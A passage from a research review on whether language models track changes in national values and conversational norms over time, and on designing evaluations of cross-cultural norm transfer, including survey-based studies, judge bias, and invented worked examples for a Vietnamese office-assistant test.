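Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested newer models and looked at each country's values as a whole instead of question by question. They used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values and draws on questions about God, abortion and respect for authority. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and participation.

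The study covers 40 countries with at least three surveys between about 1999 and 2023. Four models estimated how people in each country would answer the survey questions used to make the map in each survey year, and the researchers averaged ten attempts at every question. They also asked the models about each country without naming a year. For comparison with the errors in the first row, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

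| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the newest survey, no year named | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average lag behind the newest survey | 4.5 years | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 4.7 years |
| Share of real movement captured (10 countries with a clear direction) | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
| Reversals reproduced (out of 6) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

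When the prompt named a country, the models' answers matched that country's surveys fairly well. When it didn't, their answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the newest surveys on average, so naming the country removed well over half of the error. The fit was worst for Thailand, followed by South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. The weaker fit for South Korea is a concern for NormGenesis because a language model wrote the dataset's Korean norms, although it worked from survey answers and not from memory alone.

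To calculate the lag, Daryani and colleagues found the survey closest to the model's undated answer and counted the years between it and the newest survey. The lag can't be negative, so random errors in the model's answers raise the average instead of canceling out. The models were 0.67 to 0.97 surveys behind, which is clearly better than the 1.19 expected from picking one of each country's surveys at random. But some of the reported lag is probably noise, so it would be a mistake to treat Claude's answers as simply seven years old.

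The lag also doesn't account for changes in attitudes since the last survey. If a country was last surveyed in 2018 and opinion there had moved back towards its 2012 position by 2025, a model that correctly described attitudes that year would look out of date.

The result for change over time is more solid. In the ten countries where attitudes moved in a clear direction, such as Brazil, Germany and Turkey, every model captured only part of the change. In the four countries where attitudes hardly moved, every model showed more change than the surveys did. This matches the result in ChronoCulture, although the two studies used different models and summarised the answers differently.

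The models did worst on six countries where values moved one way and then largely turned back: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model turned sharply at the right survey and covered at least half of the real distance around the turn. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and country met this standard, two of them for Japan. For Zimbabwe, Claude turned at the right time but covered only 19% of the distance. Six countries are too few to rank the models, but the result is a reason not to ask a model to extend a trend.

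### Knowing when a country changed

Most of the 40 countries moved towards more secular and self-expressive values over this period. A model with no information about particular countries could therefore get the overall direction right in most of them by assuming that every society gradually becomes more liberal. Daryani and colleagues used a shuffling test to detect reliance on this assumption.

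1. They split each country's path into steps from one survey to the next, and did the same for the model's predictions.
2. They compared the direction of each model step with that of the real step over the same years. The score is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. They shuffled the model's steps, so that its step for 2005–2012 might be compared with what the country did in 2012–2017, and calculated the scores again.
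4. They subtracted the average shuffled score from the original one. The difference is the timing signal.

In an invented example, a country becomes more secular in one period and more self-expressive in the next. A model that predicts these steps in order scores 1, but its score falls to 0 if the steps are swapped. A second model predicts an equal shift toward secular and self-expressive values in each period. It scores about 0.71 in either order, so its timing signal is zero even though it predicts the overall direction perfectly.

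| Countries included | Gemini | Claude | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 with measurable movement | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| The 14 with four surveys | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Gemini's signal was reliably above zero in both rows, with or without the nine countries that had missing questions. Claude's was barely above zero with all 36 countries included, and not reliably above zero without those nine. GPT's was reliable only in the second row, and Qwen's in neither. Qwen also captured the largest share of the movement in the ten countries with a clear direction, so a model can predict large changes without much information about when they happened.

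However, the test compares only the directions of the steps between surveys, not their lengths. If a country moved in a straight line, quickly at first and then slowly, every ordering of the steps would give the same score, even for a model that had the timing exactly right. Most countries also had only three surveys, which leaves two steps and one way to swap them. A signal near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has no information about timing, but a clearly positive signal, like Gemini's, is fairly good evidence that it has some.

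### Why models can still look up to date

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in an earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They compared models' answers to 75 questions with responses from the last three waves of the World Values Survey, which cover 2005 to 2022. They scored agreement as one minus the distance that Saha and colleagues use, averaged over the questions. Both models in their published comparison, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, agreed most with the newest wave. They suggest this is because the people who rate answers during training hold present-day views and the internet contains more text from recent years.

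This doesn't contradict the newer studies, because the question was different. Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested which period a model's answers resemble most when the prompt names no year. A model that always described each country as it was in one fairly recent period would do well on that test, but it would fail one that required different answers for 1999 and 2020.

The result also depends on whether countries are averaged or compared separately. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, the answers of all four models, averaged over countries, were closest to the newest survey too. But when the researchers compared each country separately, the newest survey was the closest for only 36% of countries with Claude and 58% with Qwen. Both results can hold if the answers are much closer to the newest survey in some countries and slightly closer to an older one in others. Liu, Kaneko and Chu restricted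 this comparison to a small group of countries that the models already fitted relatively well, so their result may not extend to the rest.

A general liberal lean could also make a model look up to date. Most countries have been moving towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that exaggerates those values everywhere will tend to resemble the newest data. Qwen fits this description because it placed countries too far towards the secular and self-expression ends of the map and matched the newest survey more often than any other model, but had no timing signal. Gemini matched the newest survey almost as often without that lean, so its answers probably reflect more real information about recent opinion.

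The language of the prompts might change these results. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that asking models questions in a country's own language instead of English brought their answers closer to that country's opinions in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The two newer studies used English prompts, so it is unclear whether a model asked in Korean would follow changes in Korean opinion better.

### From survey attitudes to conversational norms

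These studies show how models describe opinions, and opinions on army rule or abortion don't determine how people accept a compliment. Saha and colleagues say that the benchmark leaves out everyday customs. Some survey questions, such as whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, are more relevant to conversation, but a country can come to value authority less and still keep its polite forms of address. Everyday norms do change, at very different speeds, but no one seems to have tested whether models follow those changes.

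The data also stop in 2022 or 2023. Saha and colleagues note that the next wave of the World Values Survey isn't out yet, so neither study can test whether a model reflects changes in attitudes from the past three years.

The findings are still a reason for caution about updating an old norm dataset by asking a newer model for the norms of 2026. If models treat norms as they treat attitudes, adding the year to the prompt will do little, and the new list may mix norms from different periods without labeling them. Native speakers would have to check whether each norm is current as well as whether it sounds right.

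### Ways to update a model's norms

An assistant that doesn't update may also affect its users. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled this mathematically. In their model, a personal assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and revises it at each step:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × user's current values

The learning rate λ is between 0 and 1. If the user's values change at a steady pace, the formula implies that the estimate ends up 1/λ steps behind, so an assistant with a λ of 0.1 describes the user as they were ten steps ago. The assistant also pulls the user back towards its estimate. When that pull was strong and didn't adapt, simulated users were slow to adjust as society changed, which Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in. This result follows from their assumption that assistants pull people towards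 their past values, and they didn't test real assistants. But it is a reason not to leave norms fixed in a product that people use for years.

The simplest way to update an assistant is to write the current norm into its prompt or have it retrieve the norm from a list that people keep up to date. The alternative is to let the model work out the new norm from how people behave. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated world where a newcomer runs errands in places such as a café. The community has a hidden and arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by or what shape the queue takes, and anyone who breaks it gets a visible red mark.

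After 200 steps of practice, Claude Opus 5 finished its errands without breaking the norm in 55.3% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%. The models learnt mainly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief while other agents acted against it 173 times without penalty, and gave it up only after being penalised for its own move.

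This is a grid world with invented rules, so the percentages don't carry over to conversation. The gap between following a stated norm and discovering one probably does carry over, at least roughly. In NormAd, models also did much better when the prompt included the rule than when it gave only the country's name. Discovering norms is likely to be harder in conversation, because people seldom show clearly that a norm has been broken and an assistant would have to offend someone to learn it.

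On current evidence, training is a less promising way to teach this skill. *NormGym* fine-tuned a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on 17 others. The model's success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learnt almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

A system can also store what it learns outside the model's weights. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tested this with small models in simulated conversations set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. The model has a goal, such as getting the other character to agree to something, and can reach it only by following an unstated local norm. A second model then scores how well it followed the norm. In the more successful version, the first model reviews the whole conversation and its score. It then writes down the norms it has inferred, such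 as presenting business cards with both hands, and retrieves them in similar situations later.

Updating the memory after each conversation sustained learning better than updating it after every turn, and what the models learnt also helped in new scenarios. This experiment is the closest of these to dialogue, but its norms stayed the same throughout and it did not include deletion from memory. The results therefore don't show what happens when a stored norm goes out of date. An assistant that keeps both the old norm and its replacement might retrieve either one.

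Developers could instead change the weights. Model editing alters a small part of a model to replace a specific piece of stored information, while continual learning keeps training the whole model on newer text. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) list both as possible ways to keep up with changing norms, but they didn't test either. No one else seems to have tested them on norms that changed. Editing seems poorly suited to the task because a norm such as modesty after praise isn't a single fact and affects many different replies.

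ChronoCulture gives a rough idea of the effect of newer training data without any special method. GPT-5.4, a much later model than GPT-4o, was more often accurate for both years of a pair. But its undated answers matched the newest survey in 46% of cases, compared with 47% for GPT-4o, and the changes it did predict after very strong shifts captured less of the real movement (26% against 36%). The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that a newer model can have a better general picture of a country without being better at following change.

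## How to design an evaluation that detects failed transfer

A model's score in a target culture can rise even if the model has learnt nothing about that culture, so an evaluation of transfer has to rule out other explanations for a higher score. No one seems to have run such an evaluation on norm-annotated dialogue, so both the design below and the evidence about what can go wrong draw on research that used survey questions, pictures and long written answers.

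### Wording and format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models 180 survey questions and varied only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. Two teams could therefore match the same model to different countries just because they listed the options in a different order.

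Leaving out a neutral option can also create an apparent preference. An earlier study had concluded that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues found a ranking when the model had to favour one country over another, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. A test that forces a choice between "adhered" and "violated" could produce apparent norms in the same way.

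Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put 12 models through the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and calculated a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between rewordings) / variation between models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 measurable cases (42%), which means that in those cases the noise was larger than the differences being studied. This may be too pessimistic, because the ratio would also be high for models that really do agree with one another. A clearer warning comes from a question about the importance of God, which was reworded because a model refused to answer it. The new version became the noisiest of the ten questions, and restoring the original wording lowered its median ratio from 1.45 to 0.95. Simplifying a norm while translating it risks adding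 noise in the same way.

The way researchers generate a model's answers also affects the result. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared Americans' survey answers with those of a small Mistral model that reasoned before answering. The mean squared difference was 0.022 when the model's words were drawn at random from the likely ones, and 0.188 when it always produced the most likely word. Between pairs of countries, the difference ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). Depending on the method, the same model's answers were either about as close to Americans' as a typical Western country's, or further from them than any two countries' answers were from each other.

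Such tests can still detect large differences despite the noise, and Khan and colleagues say they haven't shown cultural evaluations to be fundamentally invalid. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, all ten models that answered enough questions landed in the self-expression half of the map, as models had in earlier work, although a change in the prompt's tone moved one of them by 2.4 map units. But gains from transfer are often only a few points, so the noise may hide them.

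Using identical wording in two conditions removes some of the noise from a comparison, because any shift that affects both equally cancels out. Adding worked examples to one condition can prevent this cancellation, since they teach the model the format and may make it less sensitive to wording. A good design therefore needs a condition that teaches only the format. It should also present every item in several wordings and option orders and sample dozens of answers, as Libovický recommends. Khan and colleagues suggest registering the plan in advance, which would stop a team from choosing the wording that gives the best result.

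Even a stable test may measure the wrong thing. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen note in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a survey of 127 publications, that a model's answers to direct questions don't always match its behaviour in conversation. According to *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Shen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the values models express when questioned and what they do in scenarios involving those values.

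### The objection that culture is not a list of facts

A deeper criticism is that a test made of facts about countries can't measure cultural competence, even if its scores are reliable. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) reviewed 57 papers on culture and language technology. In 40% of the papers, researchers acknowledged that they covered only a few cultures; in 28%, that they missed variation within groups; and in 12%, that their data could not reflect change.

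Zhou and colleagues also object that many datasets collect statements of the form "in this group, people do that" from websites and social media. Such statements show what people say about a group, so the datasets consist mainly of stereotypes and omit any norm that nobody thinks to discuss. The statements can also be out of date. For example, people still describe Pittsburghers in terms that go back to the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in health care or education.

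This objection applies most directly to CultureBank's TikTok comments, and partly to NormAd's source, the Cultural Atlas, which at least draws on interviews. It applies less when a native speaker labels a particular turn in a conversation, but the annotator still has to judge the turn against a written norm, and NormDial's norms came from a list.

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies six recurring problems in 20 benchmarks, such as treating countries as cultures and treating a majority vote as the correct answer. Its table marks NormAd as having four of the six. Treating countries as cultures isn't one of the four, even though NormAd's correct answers depend on a country's name. The paper recommends involving the community in the design, recording where people disagree and repeating the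 annotation over time.

Both papers argue a position, but neither measures how much fixing these problems would change a benchmark's scores. A stereotype can also be accurate, and an assistant that doesn't know a common custom will make avoidable mistakes. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) takes the sensible middle position that proxies such as surveys and nationality give a partial view of a culture but are not useless.

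Zhou and colleagues make the most practical suggestion, which is to aim for localisation rather than general cultural competence. A team would first decide what the product does and for whom, then test only the norms that matter for that use. For example, a team can find out whether office workers in Vietnam would send the messages its model drafts, whereas the question "Does this model understand Vietnam?" has no clear answer.

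### Whether automatic judges share the model's bias

Most recent studies of free-text replies use another model as the judge. If both models are wrong about a norm in the same way, the judge will mark the mistake as correct and transfer will look successful.

There is good general evidence that model judges favor models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores a judge gave models and their similarity to the judge. Some of this relationship remained after controlling for accuracy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because both gave the same wrong answers. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider.

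For culture, the evidence is less direct. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) warns that its two judges may share the individualist bias they were looking for, but it does not check their scores against native speakers. In *JuICE* (2026), native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked mistakes in 1,050 long answers, such as putting a Bangladeshi character in a coffee shop when local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Against their marks, the best judge had an F1 of 0.51, and no judge found more than 48% of the mistakes. Judges were worst at noticing that something necessary was missing. The F1 is somewhat harsh because a mistake counted only if every human checker accepted it, so some of the judges' false alarms may have been real mistakes.

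AI judges can be biased toward non-Western ratings. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five American and five Chinese annotators rated 626 generated pictures of food, clothing and buildings on a five-point scale. Ratings were fairly consistent within each group, but the correlation between the two groups was −0.12. On pictures of Chinese subjects, six AI judges differed from the American ratings by an average of 1.83 points and from the Chinese ratings by 0.94. Judges from American companies were also closer to the Chinese ratings.

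The main cause seems to be leniency. The judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and on the disputed pictures the Chinese annotators were usually the more generous group. Telling a judge to answer as an American helped only partly, and showing it five human ratings made its bias worse. Models also tend to accept rude behaviour too readily, so a lenient judge of norms could easily pass their mistakes.

Other studies are more favourable. In *CURE* (2025), a judge's scores on 400 answers to cultural questions correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.81. But the judge and the annotators disagreed strongly on 78 answers, and about a third of those involved conflicts between norms, the cases that matter most for transfer. An average correlation can also hide a failure in one community. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 between judges and Luo raters of AI-generated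 stories, but only 0.26 to 0.40 for amaXhosa raters. The two groups were about equally consistent, so noisy human ratings probably don't explain the gap.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The ten were therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found especially weak agreement between judges on cultural sensitivity.

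An LLM judge is safer when its task is narrower. In *VideoNorms* (2025), the judge only compares the model's answer with a reference answer. The researchers expect this to prevent cultural bias, which is plausible if the references are right. However, they checked only whether the judge followed its instructions. Choosing the better of two replies is also easier than giving a score. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that in Indian languages, agreement between judges and people averaged a kappa of 0.49 for pairwise comparisons and 0.31 for direct scores.

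A test of transfer needs a judge whose errors are similar in every condition being compared. A judge that overrates American directness would favour a model trained on American dialogues, and the difference would look like transfer. People from the target culture should therefore grade a sample of replies from each condition, not just a single sample pooled across conditions.

### Five conditions for each target culture

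Suppose a team wants to use NormDial's Chinese and American dialogues to build an assistant that helps office workers in Vietnam write messages. This example, including its test items and results, is invented. The team treats Chinese culture as near to Vietnam's and American culture as distant from it, and tests the same model under five conditions.

| Condition | Examples the model gets |
|---|---|
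| None | No examples |
| Neutral | Dialogues labelled according to a rule with no cultural content |
| Distant | American dialogues |
| Near | Chinese dialogues |
| Target | Vietnamese dialogues |

A neutral dialogue might come from a helpdesk where every reply must include a ticket number. Its turns use the same labels as the other dialogues ("adhered", "violated" and "not relevant"), so the model can learn the task without learning any etiquette.

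Three differences then divide up the total gain:

format effect = neutral − none

shared-norm gain = near − neutral

local gain = target − near

The usual transfer gain, the score with near examples minus the score with none, is the sum of the format effect and the shared-norm gain, so it can be large even when no norms have transferred. The distant condition helps explain the shared-norm gain. If American examples work as well as Chinese ones, the benefit comes from norms that very different societies share, or from general practice with social situations, rather than from any similarity between China and Vietnam. Almheiri and colleagues' experiment on Arab countries had distant examples but no neutral ones.

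The conditions should differ only in the content of the examples, so each needs the same number of dialogues, similar lengths and the same mix of labels. The team should translate the examples into Vietnamese and have native speakers correct them. Otherwise, the conditions would differ in language as well as norms. The same five conditions work for fine-tuning if equal amounts of training data replace the examples in the prompt.

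Each condition needs several sets of examples, because in the Arab experiment a different choice of examples from the same country could change the gain by over 20 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across sets, the average of ten sets has a standard error of 4 / √10, or about 1.3 points.

### Finding the norms before translating any

The team should ask people in Vietnam about their norms before showing them translated ones, because reviewers of a ready-made list tend not to notice what it leaves out. MCLASH's Korean dilemmas, for instance, were adapted from English ones, so they could not include a problem with no English counterpart.

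Open questions work best at this stage. Interviewers could describe a manager praising a junior employee or a colleague asking to swap shifts, and ask what each person should say and what would sound wrong. They should also ask what most other people would think, since a person's own view can differ from shared expectations.

The rarer the norms the team wants to catch, the more people it needs to interview. If 5% of people would mention a norm, the chance that at least one of 60 people mentions it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. That suggests about 60 interviews in each group the team wants to cover, such as older people in the north or younger people in the south.

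This step would probably bring up forms of address. Vietnamese speakers usually choose their words for "I" and "you" according to relative age and relationship, so almost any message between colleagues involves a norm that English speakers don't have to think about. NormDial has no category for it. The team would need separate items for such norms, because a model could not have learned them from either source dataset.

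The team should wait until then to compare the Vietnamese norms with the Chinese and American lists. The comparison also shows whether Vietnamese norms for office messages are closer to the Chinese norms than to the American ones, which can't be inferred from geography.

### Why conflict items matter most

A conflict item is one where the source norm and the target norm require different labels. Suppose most Chinese raters say that a junior employee breaks a norm by answering a manager's praise with a plain thank you, and most Vietnamese raters say the employee doesn't. A model that calls the reply acceptable has applied the Vietnamese norm, or at least hasn't applied the Chinese one. If both groups object to ignoring the manager, a correct label for that behavior doesn't show which group's norm the model used.

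A model can get a high overall score from shared norms alone. If Chinese and Vietnamese norms match on 80% of the items, a model that applied Chinese norms perfectly to everyone would score 80% in Vietnam without any knowledge of the country. The overall score would not show that the model got every conflict item wrong.

The table gives invented results for the Vietnamese test. The last column assumes that 80% of everyday cases involve shared norms and 20% involve conflicts between Chinese and Vietnamese norms.

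| Condition | Shared items | Conflict items | Everyday mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 48% | 59.2% |
| Neutral | 74% | 58% | 70.8% |
| Distant (American) | 79% | 57% | 74.6% |
| Near (Chinese) | 82% | 50% | 75.6% |
| Target (Vietnamese) | 83% | 69% | 80.2% |

Of the 16.4-point transfer gain in the last column, 11.6 points are a format effect and only 4.8 are shared-norm gain. On conflict items, the shared-norm gain is −8 points, so the model did worse with the Chinese examples than with the neutral examples about ticket numbers. A team without the neutral condition would have missed this, because the score on conflict items still rose from 48% to 50%. The local gain is 1 point on shared items and 19 on conflict items, so money for Vietnamese data is best spent on conflict items.

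The team should include about as many conflict items where only Vietnamese raters object as items where only Chinese raters do. If the Vietnamese norm were always the more permissive one, a model that accepted everything would get a perfect score. *Jury Duty* shows how such an imbalance can mislead, since lenient judges appeared to favour the Chinese view largely because it was more generous on the disputed pictures.

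A test of only conflict items would exaggerate the risk, because most ordinary messages probably don't involve a conflict. The team can collect equal numbers of shared and conflict items to score both types precisely, then weight the scores by how often each type occurs in real messages. The team would need another set of conflict items to evaluate the American data, though the two sets could share some items.

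It is also worth running every item again with the Vietnamese norm in the prompt, as in NormAd. If the model still gets conflict items wrong, more Vietnamese examples may not help.

### Raters and disagreement

The correct answers should come from people of different ages and regions, including some outside universities and big cities. *JuICE* recruited mainly through universities and acknowledges that younger and more educated people may notice different mistakes. Chinese raters also need to judge the items, since NormDial's labels alone can't show a conflict with current Chinese norms.

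A test of 600 items with 30 Vietnamese raters per item needs 18,000 judgements, which 300 people could provide by judging 60 items each. Thirty raters per item are enough to compare groups across the whole test, but too few to measure opinion on a single item precisely, because the margin of error for an evenly divided item is about 18 percentage points either way.

The team should score models against the spread of these answers as well as the majority label. If 55% of raters accept a reply and a model predicts that 95% will, the prediction is off by 40 points, even though it gets the majority label right. With only 30 raters, even a model that predicted the exact population share would be off by about 7 points on average for an evenly divided item, so errors of that size shouldn't count against a model.

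Some disagreement will be between groups of raters. If most older raters object to a reply and most younger ones accept it, an average of 50% describes neither group. Lee, Sharma and colleagues recommend reporting how well a judge matches each group separately, and it makes sense to do the same for the models being tested. An item that divides raters this way has no single target norm, so the assistant may need to know who will read the message.

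### How many items the test needs

For a single accuracy score, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. With 70% accuracy and 225 items, roughly the size of each country's test in the Arab experiment, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way.

Comparing two conditions takes more items. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d at the usual 5% significance level. If each condition uses a separate set of items, the number needed in each set is about:

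n = 7.85 × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

For accuracy of about 70% and a difference of 5 points, this gives 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.0025, or about 1,300 items per set.

If both conditions use the same items, the team can ignore the items that both get right or both get wrong. The number then depends on the share of items, c, that only one condition gets right:

n ≈ 7.85 × c / d²

For example, if examples correct 10% of the answers and spoil another 5%, then c is 15% and the net gain is 5 points.

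| What the team wants to detect | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5-point difference, separate item sets | About 1,300 per set |
| 5-point difference, same items, c = 25% | About 790 |
| 5-point difference, same items, c = 15% | About 470 |
| 8-point difference, same items, c = 25% | About 310 |

Detecting the 8-point loss on conflict items in the Vietnamese example would therefore require about 300 conflict items. Adding shared items would not help. If the team found no difference with 300 items, it could rule out only differences larger than about 6 points, so it should not report that the Chinese data did no harm.

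These figures assume that the items are independent. If the team wrote five dialogues for each of 60 norms, and results for the same norm had a correlation of 0.2, the 300 items would give only about as much precision as 170 independent ones. It is better to cover more norms, with one or two dialogues for each.

### Role-play over several turns

The team also needs to test the assistant in conversations where nobody mentions the norm, because a model that labels turns correctly may still behave badly. A Vietnamese speaker could play a manager who praises a report and then asks for an awkward favour, while the model writes the employee's replies. If the model replies clumsily, the manager could hint at being offended, to test whether the model notices and makes amends.

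People from the country should score these conversations. *CultureConverse* had three people matched to the region score each of 1,250 simulated dialogues, 50 for every combination of region and language. It compared their scores with those of AI judges and found that combining several judges was hardly better than using the best one. The Vietnamese team could make the same comparison, then use an AI judge only for the kinds of conversation where it agrees with people.

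Raters should score fluency separately from politeness. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Estonian annotators found generated dialogues logical but too formal, as if translated from English. A Vietnamese rater could easily mistake similar stiffness for coldness.

Role-play is expensive, so the team might use only the neutral, near and target conditions. If each conversation is scored as a success or failure and about 70% succeed, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points takes about 80 conversations per condition, or 240 in all. This is enough to detect a serious failure, but the team would need the labelled items to detect small differences.

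### A subset to collect again later

Finally, the team should set aside some items to repeat in about three years, with the same wording and method of recruiting raters. It should keep these items unpublished so that later models can't train on the answers. The items should cover some norms that may be changing quickly, such as how to answer praise, and some that probably aren't.

This subset needs few items but many raters. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% in the share of people who accept a reply takes about 390 people at each date. If there are 20 items, each person could answer all of them in one short survey.

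The team should compare the full distribution of answers, because a change in the most common answer can be misleading. In the survey data of Saha and colleagues, the most common answer changed in 8.5% of the cases where opinion had hardly moved.

Items whose answers have really changed work like conflict items, with the earlier period as the source culture and the later one as the target. If 40% of raters accepted a plain thank you in 2027 and 65% did in 2030, a model that still labels it a violation is applying the old norm. Accuracy on items whose answers stayed the same can't show this.
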